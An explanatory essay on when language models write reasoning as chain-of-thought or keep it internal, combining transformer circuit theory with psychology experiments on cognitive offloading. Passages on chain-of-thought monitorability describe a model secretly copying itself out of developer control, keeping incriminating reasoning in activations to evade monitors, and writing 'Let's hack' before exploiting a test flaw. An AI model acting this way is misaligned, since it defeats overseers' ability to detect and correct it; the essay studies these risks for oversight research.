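# When language models move reasoning into visible text and when they keep it internal

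## Reasoning in text and reasoning inside the network

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one small piece at a time. When a question takes several steps to answer, the model can carry out the steps inside the network and write only the answer, or it can write the steps down and read them back before answering. Researchers call the written steps a chain-of-thought and the space where the model writes them a scratchpad. Internal reasoning is computation that leads towards the answer but never appears as text. People make a similar choice when they do a sum in their head or on paper, and psychologists have run experiments on what leads them to choose one or the other. How far those experiments can help us understand models depends on how a network produces a word.

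### How a network produces a word

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Localising Errors in Language Model Inference* (Boman, 2026) divides text generation into five operations. First, a tokeniser turns the prompt into a list of tokens. The network then computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a selection rule uses the scores to pick one. The system appends that token to the list and then converts the token into characters for a person to read. The last four operations repeat until the model produces an end marker or reaches a length limit.

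The scoring step is a forward pass, one run of the network from input to output. The network is a stack of layers. Each layer takes the numbers computed by the layer below, called activations, transforms them and passes the results to the next layer. Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021) pointed out in *Show Your Work* that because the number of layers is fixed, a model that must answer in one pass cannot spend more computation on a hard problem than on an easy one.

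Later passes can look up what the network computed at earlier positions in the text, but each layer can only use what lower layers computed there. Information therefore moves forward through the text and up through the layers, but never back down. If the network works out a partial result in its top layers and the next step of the problem needs the bottom layers, the model has to write the result as a token, which enters the next pass at the bottom. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, base their case for reading models' reasoning on this property of the transformer, the network design behind nearly all leading models. A token can carry only a small part of what the network computed, however. Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026), in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, describe billions of computations and thousands of vectors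 collapsing into a single token.

### A worked example: 62 × 79

A direct answer is one with no written reasoning before it. For example, a model asked for 62 × 79 might write only 4898. If each digit is its own token, the pass that produces the leading 4 has only the question as input, and the next pass also has the 4 and the stored activations. The model doesn't write the partial products that a schoolchild would, 558 (9 × 62) and 4340 (70 × 62). If the network computes anything like them, it does so in its activations.

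*Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (2025) studies one network that had learned to multiply without writing the steps. Its attention mechanism, the part that looks up other positions in the text, stored products of pairs of digits at some positions and retrieved them at others. Standard training on questions and answers had not produced such a mechanism. Some large models can now do much larger multiplications than 62 × 79 without writing the steps. Baherwani and colleagues gave Qwen3.5-397B, a large open model, ten example questions with answers in the prompt, and it multiplied four-digit numbers correctly 90.6% of the time with no written reasoning.

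Now the same sum in written steps. *Making LLMs Say What They Think* (2026) reproduces an attempt by Qwen3-8B, a fairly small open model, which had instructions to use long multiplication. The model wrote 558 and 4340, both correct. Then it added them and wrote 4858. The addition does not even involve a carry; the model put a 5 in the tens column, where 5 and 4 make 9. Both numbers were there in the text for it to read. Adding them was still a computation inside the network, and that is where it went wrong. (After a round of reinforcement learning, which is training that makes a model's rewarded outputs more likely, the model got the sum right.)

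So the text stores results, and the operation that leads from one written result to the next stays internal. Even writing 558 takes some internal work, since 9 × 2 is 18 and the network has to carry the 1. How much stays internal depends on the size of the steps. For 29 + 57, Nye and colleagues had their models write out every column with its carry: 9 and 7 give 6, carry 1; then 2, 5 and the carried 1 give 8, carry 0. The largest operation left to the network is then adding single digits.

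*Algorithmic Scratchpads and Curriculum Staging for Arithmetic Reasoning in Tiny Transformers* (2026) reports that very small models scored 0.0% on multi-digit multiplication when the format made one step too big. The models learned to split 983 × 43 into pieces such as 900 × 40 and to write down each product. They got the pieces right, including the zeros, but the format then required them to sum as many as nine numbers in a single step. For 983 × 43, the model answered 43992 instead of 42269.

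### From scratchpads to models that reason by default

The scratchpad in this sense comes from Nye and colleagues. They trained networks to add numbers of up to eight digits and tested them on nine and ten digits. Networks that had seen only questions and answers failed completely on the longer sums, while those with a scratchpad improved steadily as they got larger. A much larger model, given four worked examples in its prompt, raised its accuracy at evaluating polynomials from 8.8% to 20.1% when it wrote out each term. The scratchpad did not always help. After training on only 374 programming tasks, a model that traced each program line by line predicted the output correctly 5% of the time, compared with 10% for a model that answered directly.

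Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, got models to write out their reasoning without additional training. They put eight examples with worked steps into the prompt, and the largest version of Google's PaLM model rose from 17.9% to 56.9% on a set of school mathematics problems. In one control, the model wrote a row of dots instead of the steps. In another, it wrote the steps after the answer. Accuracy in both was roughly the same as when the model answered directly, so the steps helped these models because of their content and because they came before the answer. Small models gained nothing and tended to write fluent steps that made no sense. Examples soon proved unnecessary too. *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) reports that the instruction "Let's think step by step" is enough to make a model write out its steps.

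Until 2024, users had to ask a model to write out its reasoning. Developers then began training models to do so without being asked. *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) introduced OpenAI's o1, which had learned through reinforcement learning to write a long chain-of-thought before answering. On the 2024 AIME, a competition for strong high-school mathematicians, o1 solved 74% of the problems with one attempt at each, compared with 12% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-4o. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model called R1-Zero with rewards for accurate answers and for keeping to a set format. According to *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), the model's responses grew longer as training went on and its performance improved, although DeepSeek did not reward length.

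Users can no longer turn off written reasoning on many current models. Anthropic's developer guide *Thinking* lists Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2 among these models, and OpenAI rejects requests to GPT-6.2 Astra that ask for no reasoning.

### Who sees the text

A model and its developer can read the model's chain-of-thought, but users of the leading commercial models mostly cannot. Anthropic's service has no setting that returns the raw text. A different model summarizes it, and on the newer Claude models programmers have to request even the summary. OpenAI also withholds the raw text and provides a summary on request. Google offers "thought summaries" for its Gemini models. All three companies charge for generating the full hidden text.

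Ronacher (2026), in *What Is Reasoning*, observes that models whose weights anyone can download, by contrast, reveal their reasoning, which can be long and confusing. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* sets out conventions for passing on the raw reasoning text of the company's open models, which OpenAI does not offer for the models it hosts.

When OpenAI introduced o1, its reasons for hiding the chain of thought from users included user experience, competitive advantage and safety. The safety argument was that monitoring the chain of thought for signs of manipulation, for example, requires letting the model write it unaltered. OpenAI therefore could not train the chain of thought to comply with company policies, and it did not want to show users text without that training. Korbak and colleagues see a related risk in letting users read all of the reasoning, because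 developers then come under pressure to make it look safe, which may make it less reliable as evidence.

A summary of a model's reasoning is another model's account of it and plays no part in the reasoning itself. Boman notes that later passes read the list of tokens, not the characters on the screen, and Anthropic confirms that the model doing the thinking does not receive the summary.

### A person's notes and a model's text

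When people work something out with pencil and paper, they are doing what psychologists call cognitive offloading. Risko and Gilbert, in *Cognitive Offloading* (2016), define it as physical action that changes a task so that it demands less of the mind. Other examples are tilting one's head to look at a rotated picture and setting a phone reminder for an appointment. Their review examines what triggers offloading and how it affects people's thinking. Both questions can also be asked about language models, with a network's activations compared to a person's memory and its text to the person's notes.

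*Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the scratchpad as a persistent working memory into which a model can offload computation. There is also some evidence from inside networks. *Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how models reason over several steps, describes components that attend to steps the model has already written. In a counting task, one of these attends to "Step 4" to produce "Step 5". The survey also covers studies of reasoning without text, in which early layers find an intermediate fact and later layers use it.

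Still, the comparison is weak in ways that matter from the start. A person multiplying 62 by 79 in their head can hold on to 558, work out the other product and come back to 558 afterwards. Their notes save effort and guard against forgetting. A network has no way of taking a result from its late layers back to its early ones except by writing it, so for a long enough chain of steps the text is a condition of doing the computation at all. (How long is long enough has partly formal answers, which depend on the network's depth.)

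Text is also the model's normal output. A person has to stop and pick up a pen to make a note, whereas a model emits a token at the end of every pass, and if it doesn't write a reasoning step, it writes the answer. Taken literally, Risko and Gilbert's definition does not apply, because the model has no separate physical action to take or skip.

Risko and Gilbert explain offloading through metacognition, meaning people's judgements of their own abilities and mental processes and how they act on those judgements. People write things down when a task feels hard or they distrust their memory. R1-Zero's lengthening responses can be explained without metacognition, because training rewarded correct answers and longer responses were presumably correct more often. Whether models also have something that functions as a judgement of difficulty is an empirical question, and a model that writes a page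 of reasoning for an easy sum does not settle it.

### Two reasons for wanting reasoning in text

The model may need its written reasoning to solve the task, and an overseer, whether a person or an automated monitor, may need it to understand what the model is doing. In 2022, Wei and colleagues recommended chain-of-thought both as a way to give harder problems more computation and as an "interpretable window" into the model's behaviour. People often treat these uses as one, because in a clear piece of arithmetic the same lines serve both.

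Written reasoning can be useful to a model even when people find it hard to read, and the reverse is also possible. R1-Zero reasoned well, but its text was hard to follow and mixed languages, apparently mostly English and Chinese, with no obvious harm to the model. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the company collected thousands of examples of reasoning in a conversational style, then trained the successor model on them and for language consistency. In the opposite case, a frontier model writes out 62 × 79 in tidy steps when it could have answered directly. An overseer can read every step, but the model didn't need them and may not have used them to reach the answer.

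Korbak and colleagues argue that the gravest kinds of misconduct, such as a model secretly copying itself out of its developer's control, probably take long planning. The model would have to write out that planning in text that people can read by default. When a model doesn't need to write out its reasoning, a monitor depends on what they call the model's propensity to think out loud, which later training could weaken.

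If developers reward only the final answer during reinforcement learning, training shapes the chain-of-thought much as it shapes activations, by reinforcing whatever helps produce a rewarded answer. This puts no direct pressure on the text to look harmless, which is a reason to take the text seriously, but it also puts no direct pressure on the text to stay readable. On this account, the text stays readable mostly because models pick up the habit of ordinary language from human writing before reinforcement learning begins.

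Korbak and colleagues acknowledge a gap in the argument. If a model needs to reason in text to complete a task, some of its reasoning will be visible, but the incriminating part might be short enough to stay in the activations, leaving only innocent reasoning in the text. Monitors have caught models writing things like "Let's hack" before exploiting a flaw in a test, but nobody knows how many of those models needed to write it and how many only tended to.

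## What makes people write things down

An experimenter can test whether people need their notes by having them do the same task without writing anything down. Risko and Dunn (2015) did this with lists of two to ten letters, which participants heard and then typed in order. In one part of the experiment, participants could write the letters down as they heard them, and in the other they had to rely on memory. When they could write, they chose to do so more often for longer lists.

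### Long lists, short lists and habit

*The role of short-term memory, type of practice and metacognitive judgments* (2025) repeats this experiment with 158 students. The screen showed the length of each list before the letters followed at one per second. The students did 30 lists with pencil and paper in front of them and then 30 without.

| Letters in the list | Lists written down | Accuracy with paper available | Accuracy without paper |
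|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24% | 99% | 97% |
| 4 | 37% | 91% | 92% |
| 6 | 78% | 85% | 35% |
| 8 | 94% | 80% | 7% |
| 10 | 97% | 68% | 1% |

The share of lists that the students wrote down rose most between four and six letters, where accuracy without paper also fell sharply. But they also wrote down more than a third of the four-letter lists, even though having paper made no difference to accuracy at that length.

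Morrison and Richmond (2020), in *Offloading items from memory*, ran the same task with 114 students and found that those who wrote down two-letter lists got fewer of them right than they did from memory alone. Only 39 students ever wrote down lists that short, so the result is tentative. Morrison and Richmond guess that writing always takes a little attention away from listening, but that this is noticeable only when writing has no benefit to offset it.

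Studies disagree on whether people with poorer memories write more. Risko and Dunn found that they do. Morrison and Richmond found almost no correlation (−0.012) between unaided accuracy and how often people wrote, though their sample was large enough to detect a moderate one. In the 2025 experiment, the overall correlation was weak and not statistically significant (−0.15), but students with better memories did write less on lists of intermediate length. This makes sense because nearly everyone can remember two letters and almost nobody can remember ten, so ability can only make a difference in between.

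Some of the unnecessary writing was habit. Before the experiment, one group of students practised on lists of two, four and six letters and another on lists of six, eight and ten. The group that practised on the longer lists later wrote down 34% of the two-letter lists and 49% of the four-letter lists, compared with 13% and 24% in the other group. The groups did not differ on lists of six or more letters. The extra writing didn't make the students more accurate overall. *The role of short-term memory, type of practice and metacognitive judgments* attributes the habit to perseveration, or sticking with a strategy that worked before, which avoids the effort of deciding again each time.

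### The cost of looking something up

A note is only useful if someone reads it, and reading takes time too. To study when people look back at information, Ballard, Hayhoe and Pelz (1995) used a task that involved no writing. People copied a pattern of eight coloured blocks that stayed in view, so for each block they could either remember what they had seen or look again.

Pelz (1995), in *Visual Representations in a Natural Visuo-motor Task*, tracked people's eyes as they copied a pattern of real blocks on a board. On average, they looked at the pattern about one and a half times per block. In the most common sequence, a person looked at the pattern, picked up a block, looked at the pattern again and put the block down. Pelz interprets the first look as being for the colour and the second for the position, so that people held only one fact in mind at a time. They could have held more, since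 in an earlier version of the task, in which the pattern disappeared before copying began, people reproduced up to four blocks from memory with few errors.

Pelz then moved the pattern further away, so that people had to turn their head and body to see it, which added about 0.4 seconds to each look. The average number of looks per block fell from 1.43 to 1.17, and eight of the nine participants looked less often. None switched to memorizing several blocks at once. Making all the blocks the same colour also reduced looks, from 1.6 to 1.0 per block among four participants, presumably because there was less to find out.

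Later experiments hid the pattern behind a window that people had to open. When Grinschgl and colleagues (2021) added a delay to each opening, people opened the window less often and made worse copies. Patrick and colleagues (2015) found that people who had trained with a delay kept opening the window less often after it was removed, so habit can also lead people to rely on memory.

Gray and Fu (2004) varied both the effort of looking something up and the effort of recalling it. They hypothesized that when people don't deliberately choose a method, they default to whichever takes the least effort. People relied on imperfect memory instead of looking up perfect information, even when this saved them only a fraction of a second and even when it led to more mistakes.

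Pelz explains the trade-off differently from Gray and Fu. For Pelz, people keep looking because holding things in mind is demanding compared with moving their eyes. Gray and Fu compare recalling a fact, glancing at it and reaching for it only by the effort each takes. Both explanations predict that people will remember more when looking gets slower. But if people were generally reluctant to use their memory, it would be odd for them to rely on it to save a moment when doing so causes errors, so on this point Gray and Fu's results favour their own account. Luo and Franchak (2022) list influences other than effort that researchers have found, including time limits, how serious a mistake would be and how predictable the information is.

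### A choice with a break-even point

These experiments show what leads people to write things down or rely on memory, but not whether they choose well. To judge that, researchers need to know which choice would have been best, and Gilbert and colleagues (2020) designed a task where this can be determined.

The participant sees a box containing six numbered circles and drags them to the bottom edge in numerical order. Each time a circle leaves the box, a new one with the next number appears in its place. Most are yellow. Occasionally a new circle appears in blue, orange or pink, the colours of the other three edges, and fades to yellow after two seconds. When its number comes up, the participant must remember to drag it to the edge of the matching colour. A round in the original version had 25 circles, ten of them special, so people had to remember several of these intentions at once.

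As soon as a special circle appears, the participant can easily move it next to the edge where it will have to go later. Its position then serves as a reminder, like an umbrella left by the front door, so the participant doesn't have to rely on memory.

Before some rounds, the participant chooses between relying on memory and using reminders. Each special circle is worth 10 points if they rely on memory and 1 to 9 points, varying from round to round, if they use reminders. In other rounds, the program either locks the circles in place so that the participant can't set reminders, or requires a reminder for every special circle. These forced rounds measure how accurate the participant is with each method.

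The best choice follows from the two accuracies. Call the full points F, the person's unaided accuracy a, their accuracy with reminders r, and the points on offer with reminders v. A special circle then earns F × a points on average from memory and v × r points with a reminder. The two methods are equally good when v × r = F × a, so the break-even value b is

b = (F × a) / r

Suppose a hypothetical participant gets 54% of the special circles right from memory and 90% with reminders. The break-even value is 10 × 0.54 / 0.90 = 6 points. If the offer for using reminders is 5 points, this person would earn an average of 5.4 points per circle from memory and 4.5 with reminders, so they should rely on memory. If the offer is 7 points, they would average 6.3 with reminders, which makes reminders the better choice.

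The researchers estimate where people actually switch by fitting an S-shaped curve to their choices across all the offers. The reminder bias is the break-even value minus this switching point, so a positive number means too many reminders. If the invented participant switches to reminders at 4.5 points, the bias is 6 − 4.5 = 1.5. The calculation is different for each person, so someone with a poor memory may set a great many reminders and still set too few.

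People set too many reminders on average. Boldt, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Transdiagnostic compulsivity is associated with reduced reminder setting*, tested 600 people, who remembered 59.2% of the special circles unaided and 96.1% with reminders. Their average bias, the gap between the break-even offer and the offer at which they switched to reminders, was 0.52 points. Ngai and Gilbert (2026), in *Metacognitive training facilitates optimal cognitive offloading*, found a larger bias of 1.60 points in a group without special training, which had a break-even offer of 6.66 points but switched at 5.06. People vary widely, and some use fewer reminders than they should. Choices do follow need to some extent. In the sample of 600, people with a lower break-even offer also tended to switch at a lower offer, with a correlation of 0.36.

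A bias of this size lowers the score only slightly. With the average accuracies of Ngai and Gilbert's untrained group, a person who accepts reminders at 6 points earns about 5.8 points per circle instead of 6.5. The formula also counts only points, so a reminder bias that lowers the score is not necessarily a mistake. The person may prefer to give up 0.7 points to avoid the strain of remembering.

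### Distrust of one's own memory

The metacognitive explanation, that people set reminders when they think they will forget, has the most research behind it. Gilbert (2015) tested it by having people do a simpler version of the circle task from memory and say how well they expected to do, then letting them set reminders. People with poor unaided accuracy set more reminders, and so did people with low confidence, even after Gilbert controlled for accuracy. In one experiment, confidence and accuracy were practically unrelated (a correlation of −0.01), yet confidence still predicted who would use reminders.

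Of two people with equally good memories, the less confident one sets more reminders. This counts against the simpler explanation that people learn from experience where reminders help and set them there out of habit, without assessing their own memory. Habit could explain why people set more reminders when they have three things to remember instead of one, or when an arithmetic question interrupts them, but it doesn't explain the effect of confidence.

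In most of these experiments, participants set reminders because someone had shown them how, but in daily life people usually have to think of it themselves. Boldt and Gilbert (2019), in *Confidence guides spontaneous cognitive offloading*, analysed data from 363 people, 188 with instructions for setting reminders and 175 without. The second group had to be able to discover reminders without a hint and without feeling that they were breaking the rules, so Boldt and Gilbert used a cover story in which the circles started out uncharged. Participants first charged each circle by dragging it over a picture of a battery, which taught them that they were free to move circles around. Later the battery disappeared and clicking a circle was enough to charge it, so anyone who still dragged a special circle towards its edge was probably setting a reminder.

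People without instructions invented the strategy too, though they used it less than the others. In both groups, those with less confidence in their memory set more reminders, whatever their actual ability. Morrison and Richmond point out that unaided accuracy had no significant relationship with reminder setting in these data. Boldt and Gilbert suggested that a lack of feedback might explain this, since nobody in their experiment learned when they had made an error. If so, people can match their offloading to their ability only when they get feedback on how they are doing.

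The link with confidence also appears in tasks other than the one with circles. In an experiment by Dunn and Risko (2016), people could tilt their heads to read tilted text, and they did so more in the condition they thought was harder, even when it wasn't. In *A role for metamemory in cognitive offloading* (Hu, Luo and Fleming, 2019), people could ask for hints while recalling word pairs. Lower confidence went with more requests, again with performance held constant.

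Researchers have to change people's confidence to show that it causes offloading and does not just accompany it. Gilbert and colleagues (2020) gave people easy or hard practice and described their results in encouraging or discouraging terms, without lying about the score. Easy practice and encouragement made people more confident and less reliant on reminders, but no more accurate. However, people who had both became overconfident and still set more reminders than was optimal, so too little confidence cannot explain why they set too many.

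The effect of confidence may also depend on the task. Grinschgl and colleagues gave people false feedback about their memory and then had them copy patterns from a window. According to *Individual differences in cognitive offloading* (2021), those with lowered confidence believed they had offloaded more, but their behaviour had not changed. Confidence also did not predict how often people wrote in the letter experiment with 158 students.

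### Confidence in general and confidence in this task

A person may distrust their memory for circles in particular, or may tend to distrust their abilities in general. If a general tendency drives offloading, making people more realistic about one skill could change how they use aids for many others.

Gilbert (2015) tested whether generally less confident people set more reminders in a memory task. Participants also did two visual tasks, in which they compared pairs of grids and rated their confidence after each judgement. The program adjusted the difficulty so that everyone was right about 70% of the time, so differences in confidence should have reflected personality rather than skill. People who were less confident about the grids did set more reminders, but the correlation was weak (−0.13, compared with −0.21 for confidence in memory itself).

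That study measured only how often people set reminders, not whether they set too many. Sachdeva and Gilbert (2024), in *Intention offloading*, therefore combined the grids with the break-even task and tested 138 people. Confidence about the grids again predicted the number of reminders, but not the bias toward setting more than needed. This was because adjusting the difficulty had not removed all the differences in ability. People who were unsure about the grids were also somewhat less able, so they needed some of the extra reminders they set. Sachdeva and Gilbert conclude that both general and task-specific confidence influence offloading, but general confidence did not explain the bias.

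### Whether correcting confidence corrects the choice

If people set too many reminders because they underestimate their memory, showing them how good it is should reduce the excess. Engeler and Gilbert (2020), in *The effect of metacognitive training on confidence and strategic reminder setting*, tested this with 116 people. Everyone played nine practice rounds, five from memory and four with reminders. Half of the participants also predicted their accuracy before each round and afterwards saw their prediction, their actual score and a statement of whether they had overestimated, underestimated or correctly judged themselves.

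The training made people's confidence more accurate. People without it underestimated their unaided accuracy by 14.6 percentage points on average, compared with 0.8 for people with it. But the training did not improve their choices. The average reminder bias was 1.64 points in the trained group and 1.16 in the untrained group, so trained people still gave up points to use reminders instead of relying on their memory.

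Engeler and Gilbert's best guess was that people prefer to avoid the effort of remembering. They paid every participant the same amount, so nobody lost money by choosing badly. In another experiment, Sachdeva and Gilbert (2020) paid people according to their points, and the bias shrank but did not disappear. This suggests that effort is part of the explanation, but it doesn't rule out others that Engeler and Gilbert mention. Some people may prefer a steady score to a higher but less predictable one, and some may not want to look stupid.

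Ngai and Gilbert repeated the training, but promised a £1 bonus to everyone who scored in the top half and used a version of the task that measures the switching point more precisely. The practice consisted of five rounds from memory. In their first experiment, with 164 people, those who had made predictions and received feedback underestimated themselves by 11.1 percentage points just before the main task, compared with 17.9 in the control group. This time their choices also improved, with an average reminder bias of 0.81 points, compared with 1.60 in the control group.

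A second experiment, with 416 people, tested the training's components. One group had ordinary practice, another made predictions, a third made predictions and saw their scores, and the last received the full feedback. The average bias did not fall, at 0.79 points with ordinary practice and 1.13 with the full training. But people's distance from their own break-even point, in either direction, fell from 2.42 points with ordinary practice to 1.99 with the full training.

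The two measures can disagree because some people use too many reminders and others too few. If one person has a bias of +2 and another has a bias of −2, their average bias is zero. If training halves both biases, the average is still zero, but each person now chooses better. Training that corrects overconfidence in some people and underconfidence in others should produce this pattern. However, Ngai and Gilbert preregistered the average bias as their main measure and did not preregister the analysis of distance, which weakens the support from the second experiment.

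People made better choices when they saw their scores, but not when they made predictions without feedback. Also telling them whether they had over- or underestimated did not improve their choices further. The group that saw only their predictions and scores came closest to the break-even point, at an average distance of 1.86 points.

The two studies suggest that correcting confidence can improve offloading, but only partly. The full training in Ngai and Gilbert's second experiment removed less than a fifth of the distance. Some of what remained is presumably noise, since each person's switching point came from just 16 choices. It is also unclear why training changed choices in 2026 but not in 2020. The bonus is a plausible explanation, because people with money at stake have less reason to avoid effort, but Ngai and Gilbert changed the task at the same time. Giving the same training with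 and without a bonus could show whether the bonus made the difference.

### Offloading as a decision about value

Gilbert (2024) treats offloading as a decision in which people choose the option that is worth most to them. Memory is limited, so keeping one thing in mind leaves less room for others. A reminder avoids that problem but takes some time and physical effort to set up. People weigh both drawbacks against how much the information matters.

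Confidence matters in this account because the value of relying on memory depends on how likely one is to remember, but it is only one of several factors. People can judge their memory correctly and still set a reminder because remembering is tiring or because they need to keep something else in mind. That would explain why both the people with accurate confidence and the overconfident people in Engeler and Gilbert's study used too many reminders.

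The account also fits results that have little to do with confidence. People look things up less when there is a delay, because looking takes longer. Dupont and colleagues (2023) found that people prefer to offload the most valuable information, which would be the worst to forget. Offloading also depends on people's goals. Weis and Wiese (2019) had people compare two patterns at different angles, either in their heads or by turning a knob that rotated one of them on the screen. People told to be fast used the knob less than people told to be accurate. In one experiment in *Consequences of cognitive offloading* (2021), people offloaded less when they expected a later memory test, which makes sense because offloading tends to leave people with a poorer memory of the material.

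Such an account is weak because it can explain almost any choice after the event by assuming a suitable drawback. It becomes testable when researchers measure the drawbacks separately, but the results of doing so are mixed. If effort discourages writing, people who find writing more of an effort should write less. Among the 158 students in the letter experiment, ratings of effort did not predict how often they wrote, while motivation to get the letters right did. However, writing down a few letters takes so little work that differences in rated effort may not have had much effect.

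Habit is harder for this account to explain. If the students had weighed up each list afresh, they would have treated a two-letter list the same way after easy practice as after hard practice, and they did not. Weis and Kunde (2024) argue that deciding between methods and switching between them also take effort, so it can be better to stay with a slightly worse method. With that addition the account covers the result, but it becomes hard to distinguish from the claim that people do what they are used to doing.

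### Three questions for language models

Difficulty prompts people to write things down, but they also write down things they could easily remember. To test whether difficulty also prompts a model to write, researchers have to measure it by how often the model fails when it cannot write, because a problem that is hard for people may be easy for a model. They also need to test for habit, since a model trained mostly on hard problems might write at length about easy ones for the same reason as the students who had practised on long lists.

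People may write less when writing takes more time or effort. Gray and Fu found that an extra 0.4 seconds per look was enough to change what people did. A long chain-of-thought takes users' time and costs them money, but this can affect how much a model writes only if its training or instructions make length matter. If they do, Gray and Fu's results suggest checking whether the model writes less only where it doesn't need the text, or also where writing less makes its answers worse.

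Researchers could use the break-even task to test whether a model's choice to write out its reasoning follows real need or a mistaken estimate of it. They would test the model on the same questions with and without written reasoning, work out when writing is worthwhile, and then let the model choose. They could also ask it beforehand how well it expects to do without writing, and check whether its answer predicts its choice after controlling for its actual accuracy. In people, such expectations often do predict the choice. A model might instead write whenever a question resembles those it wrote about in training, in which case its choice would not rest on an estimate that could be corrected.

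## How much a model can compute before it must write

A model that answers directly has to finish computing within a fixed number of layers, whereas a person doing a sum in their head can continue for as long as their memory holds out. The fixed number of layers limits how many steps the model can take in sequence, though it can take a great many in parallel.

### A chain of lookups

Suppose a prompt lists everyone in a large company with their boss, starting at the top, so that each person comes after their boss. The prompt ends with the question "Who is ten levels above Ada?" The model has to look up Ada's boss, then that person's boss, and so on, and each lookup depends on the result of the one before.

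Suppose the network has four layers and each can do one lookup. One pass then gets four levels up. If the model writes down the name it finds there, that name enters the next pass at the first layer, and all four layers are available again. The second pass reaches level eight, and the model writes that name too. The third reaches level ten, which is the answer. So the model needs to write two names before the answer, assuming that each name is a single token.

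In the same four layers, the network could go four levels up from every person on the list, because each layer works on all positions in the text at once. A wider network could store more facts about each person. But to go more than four levels up from Ada by this method, it would need more layers or more text.

### Theorems about transformers

Computer scientists study this limit by comparing transformers with circuits. A circuit is a set of simple gates joined by wires, and each gate turns the bits it receives into one new bit. Its size is the number of gates, and its depth is the length of the longest path from an input to the output.

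A transformer that answers directly can solve only problems that shallow circuits can solve, however long the input gets. If it can write enough intermediate steps first, it can solve any problem that an ordinary computer can solve in a reasonable time.

Let n be the length of the input in tokens. The number of layers stays fixed as n grows, while the width of the network may grow polynomially (no faster than some fixed power of n). Most of the theorems also assume that the network stores each number in about log n bits, which is enough to record a position in the text (17 bits for 128,000 tokens). Under these assumptions, a transformer without written steps can solve only problems in the class TC0. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, define TC0 as the problems solvable by circuits of fixed depth and polynomial size. The gates compute AND, OR, NOT or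 majority, and all except NOT can take any number of inputs.

*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) proves a tighter limit for networks that store numbers in a fixed number of bits, as real ones do. Without written steps, such a network can do no more than fixed-depth circuits that lack majority gates. Those circuits provably cannot tell whether a long string of zeros and ones contains an odd number of ones. With one written step per symbol the task becomes easy, because the model can write whether the count of ones so far is "odd" or "even", using only its last answer and the next symbol.

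When numbers have log n bits, the gap between direct answers and written reasoning depends on an unproved conjecture, usually that TC0 does not contain all of NC1, the class of problems solvable by circuits with two-input gates and a depth that grows with log n. Most specialists believe this, but in August 2026 Kolaitis and Sengupta wrote that it was still open whether TC0 contains every problem that a computer can solve in polynomial time. If it does, a wide enough transformer could in principle solve all of those problems directly.

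Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought*, applied the conjecture to two school tasks: working out expressions with brackets and solving systems of linear equations. They used arithmetic modulo a prime number, so every number is a single token and nothing needs rounding. If the conjecture holds, for any fixed number of layers and any polynomial limit on width, there is an input length at which every such transformer fails if it must answer directly. Yet a network with five layers and a fixed width can solve expressions of any length if it writes out the steps. At each step it carries out one operation and copies the rest. Modulo 7, for example, (2 + 3) × 4 − 6 becomes 5 × 4 − 6, then 6 − 6, then 0. Four layers are enough for the equations.

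Feng and colleagues argue that a direct answer fails because too much of the computation must be done in sequence, not because there is too much arithmetic.

### How many written steps it takes

A few written steps add little to what a transformer can compute. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) shows how a transformer's computational power grows with the number of steps, and Li and colleagues made the result more precise for very short reasoning.

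| Written steps for an input of n tokens | What a transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC0 |
| About log n | Still only problems in TC0 |
| About n | Everything that a machine with a fixed number of internal states can solve, and possibly more |
| Up to a fixed power of n | Exactly the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time |

The surprising result in the second row has a simple proof. If the model writes only about log n tokens, the number of possible texts is at most a fixed power of n. A circuit can check all of them in parallel and keep the one in which every token follows from those before it. This takes many more gates but hardly any extra depth.

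For the last row, Merrill and Sabharwal showed that a transformer can imitate a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, by writing one token for each of the machine's steps. A Turing machine reads and writes symbols on a long tape. The transformer has no tape, so its tokens record each symbol written and each move left or right. The network adds up the moves to get the machine's current position, then retrieves the symbol last written there.

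The construction relies on some nonstandard assumptions: attention must pick out one position or average evenly over several, no position can attend to itself, and the network rescales its activations in a slightly unusual way. The upper limits in the table do not depend on them.

Li and colleagues showed that with T written steps, a transformer can simulate any circuit of T gates. Each token is the output of one gate, and the next pass looks up the outputs it needs to compute the next gate. Each pass therefore computes only one gate, however deep the circuit is. A row of dots doesn't record these outputs, and Li and colleagues give this as the reason dots did not help in Wei and colleagues' experiment.

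Li and colleagues also trained small transformers on tasks of this kind. In one, the model had to work out the combined effect of a series of rearrangements of five items. Without written steps, accuracy was mostly about 20%, the same as guessing. Written steps could help just by adding intermediate results to the training data, so they trained other models to predict the same results without being able to read them back. Those models did not learn the task well either, so the benefit came from reading the results back.

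The theorems concern what a network could compute on arbitrarily long inputs with some setting of its weights. They don't show that training will find those weights, and they don't give the input length at which a particular model must start writing out its reasoning. Kolaitis and Sengupta call connecting such theorems to trained models a central challenge for the field.

### Going back to the bottom without writing

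The theorems about direct answers assume that activations never return from the top of the network to the bottom. Some newer designs drop this restriction.

A looped transformer, or recurrent-depth network, runs the same layers several times before it produces a token. The activations at every position after one round become the input to the next. In the company example, the model would get eight levels above Ada in two rounds and reach the tenth in a third, without writing any of the names in between.

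Coconut, a continuous latent reasoning design from Meta, feeds back only the activations at the last position. At the end of a pass, the model can skip choosing a token and use these activations, which may be thousands of numbers, as its next input. After a series of such steps, it returns to producing words. The steps resemble a chain of thought but produce no readable text.

Xu and Sato (2026) compared both designs with written reasoning in *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought*. Their main result is that the number of rounds a latent model needs grows with the depth of the problem, while the number of written steps grows with its size. For example, if a formula has 1,023 operations arranged in ten levels, and each level needs only the results of the one below, a wide enough latent model can evaluate it in ten rounds. A model that writes down one result at a time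 needs 1,023 steps.

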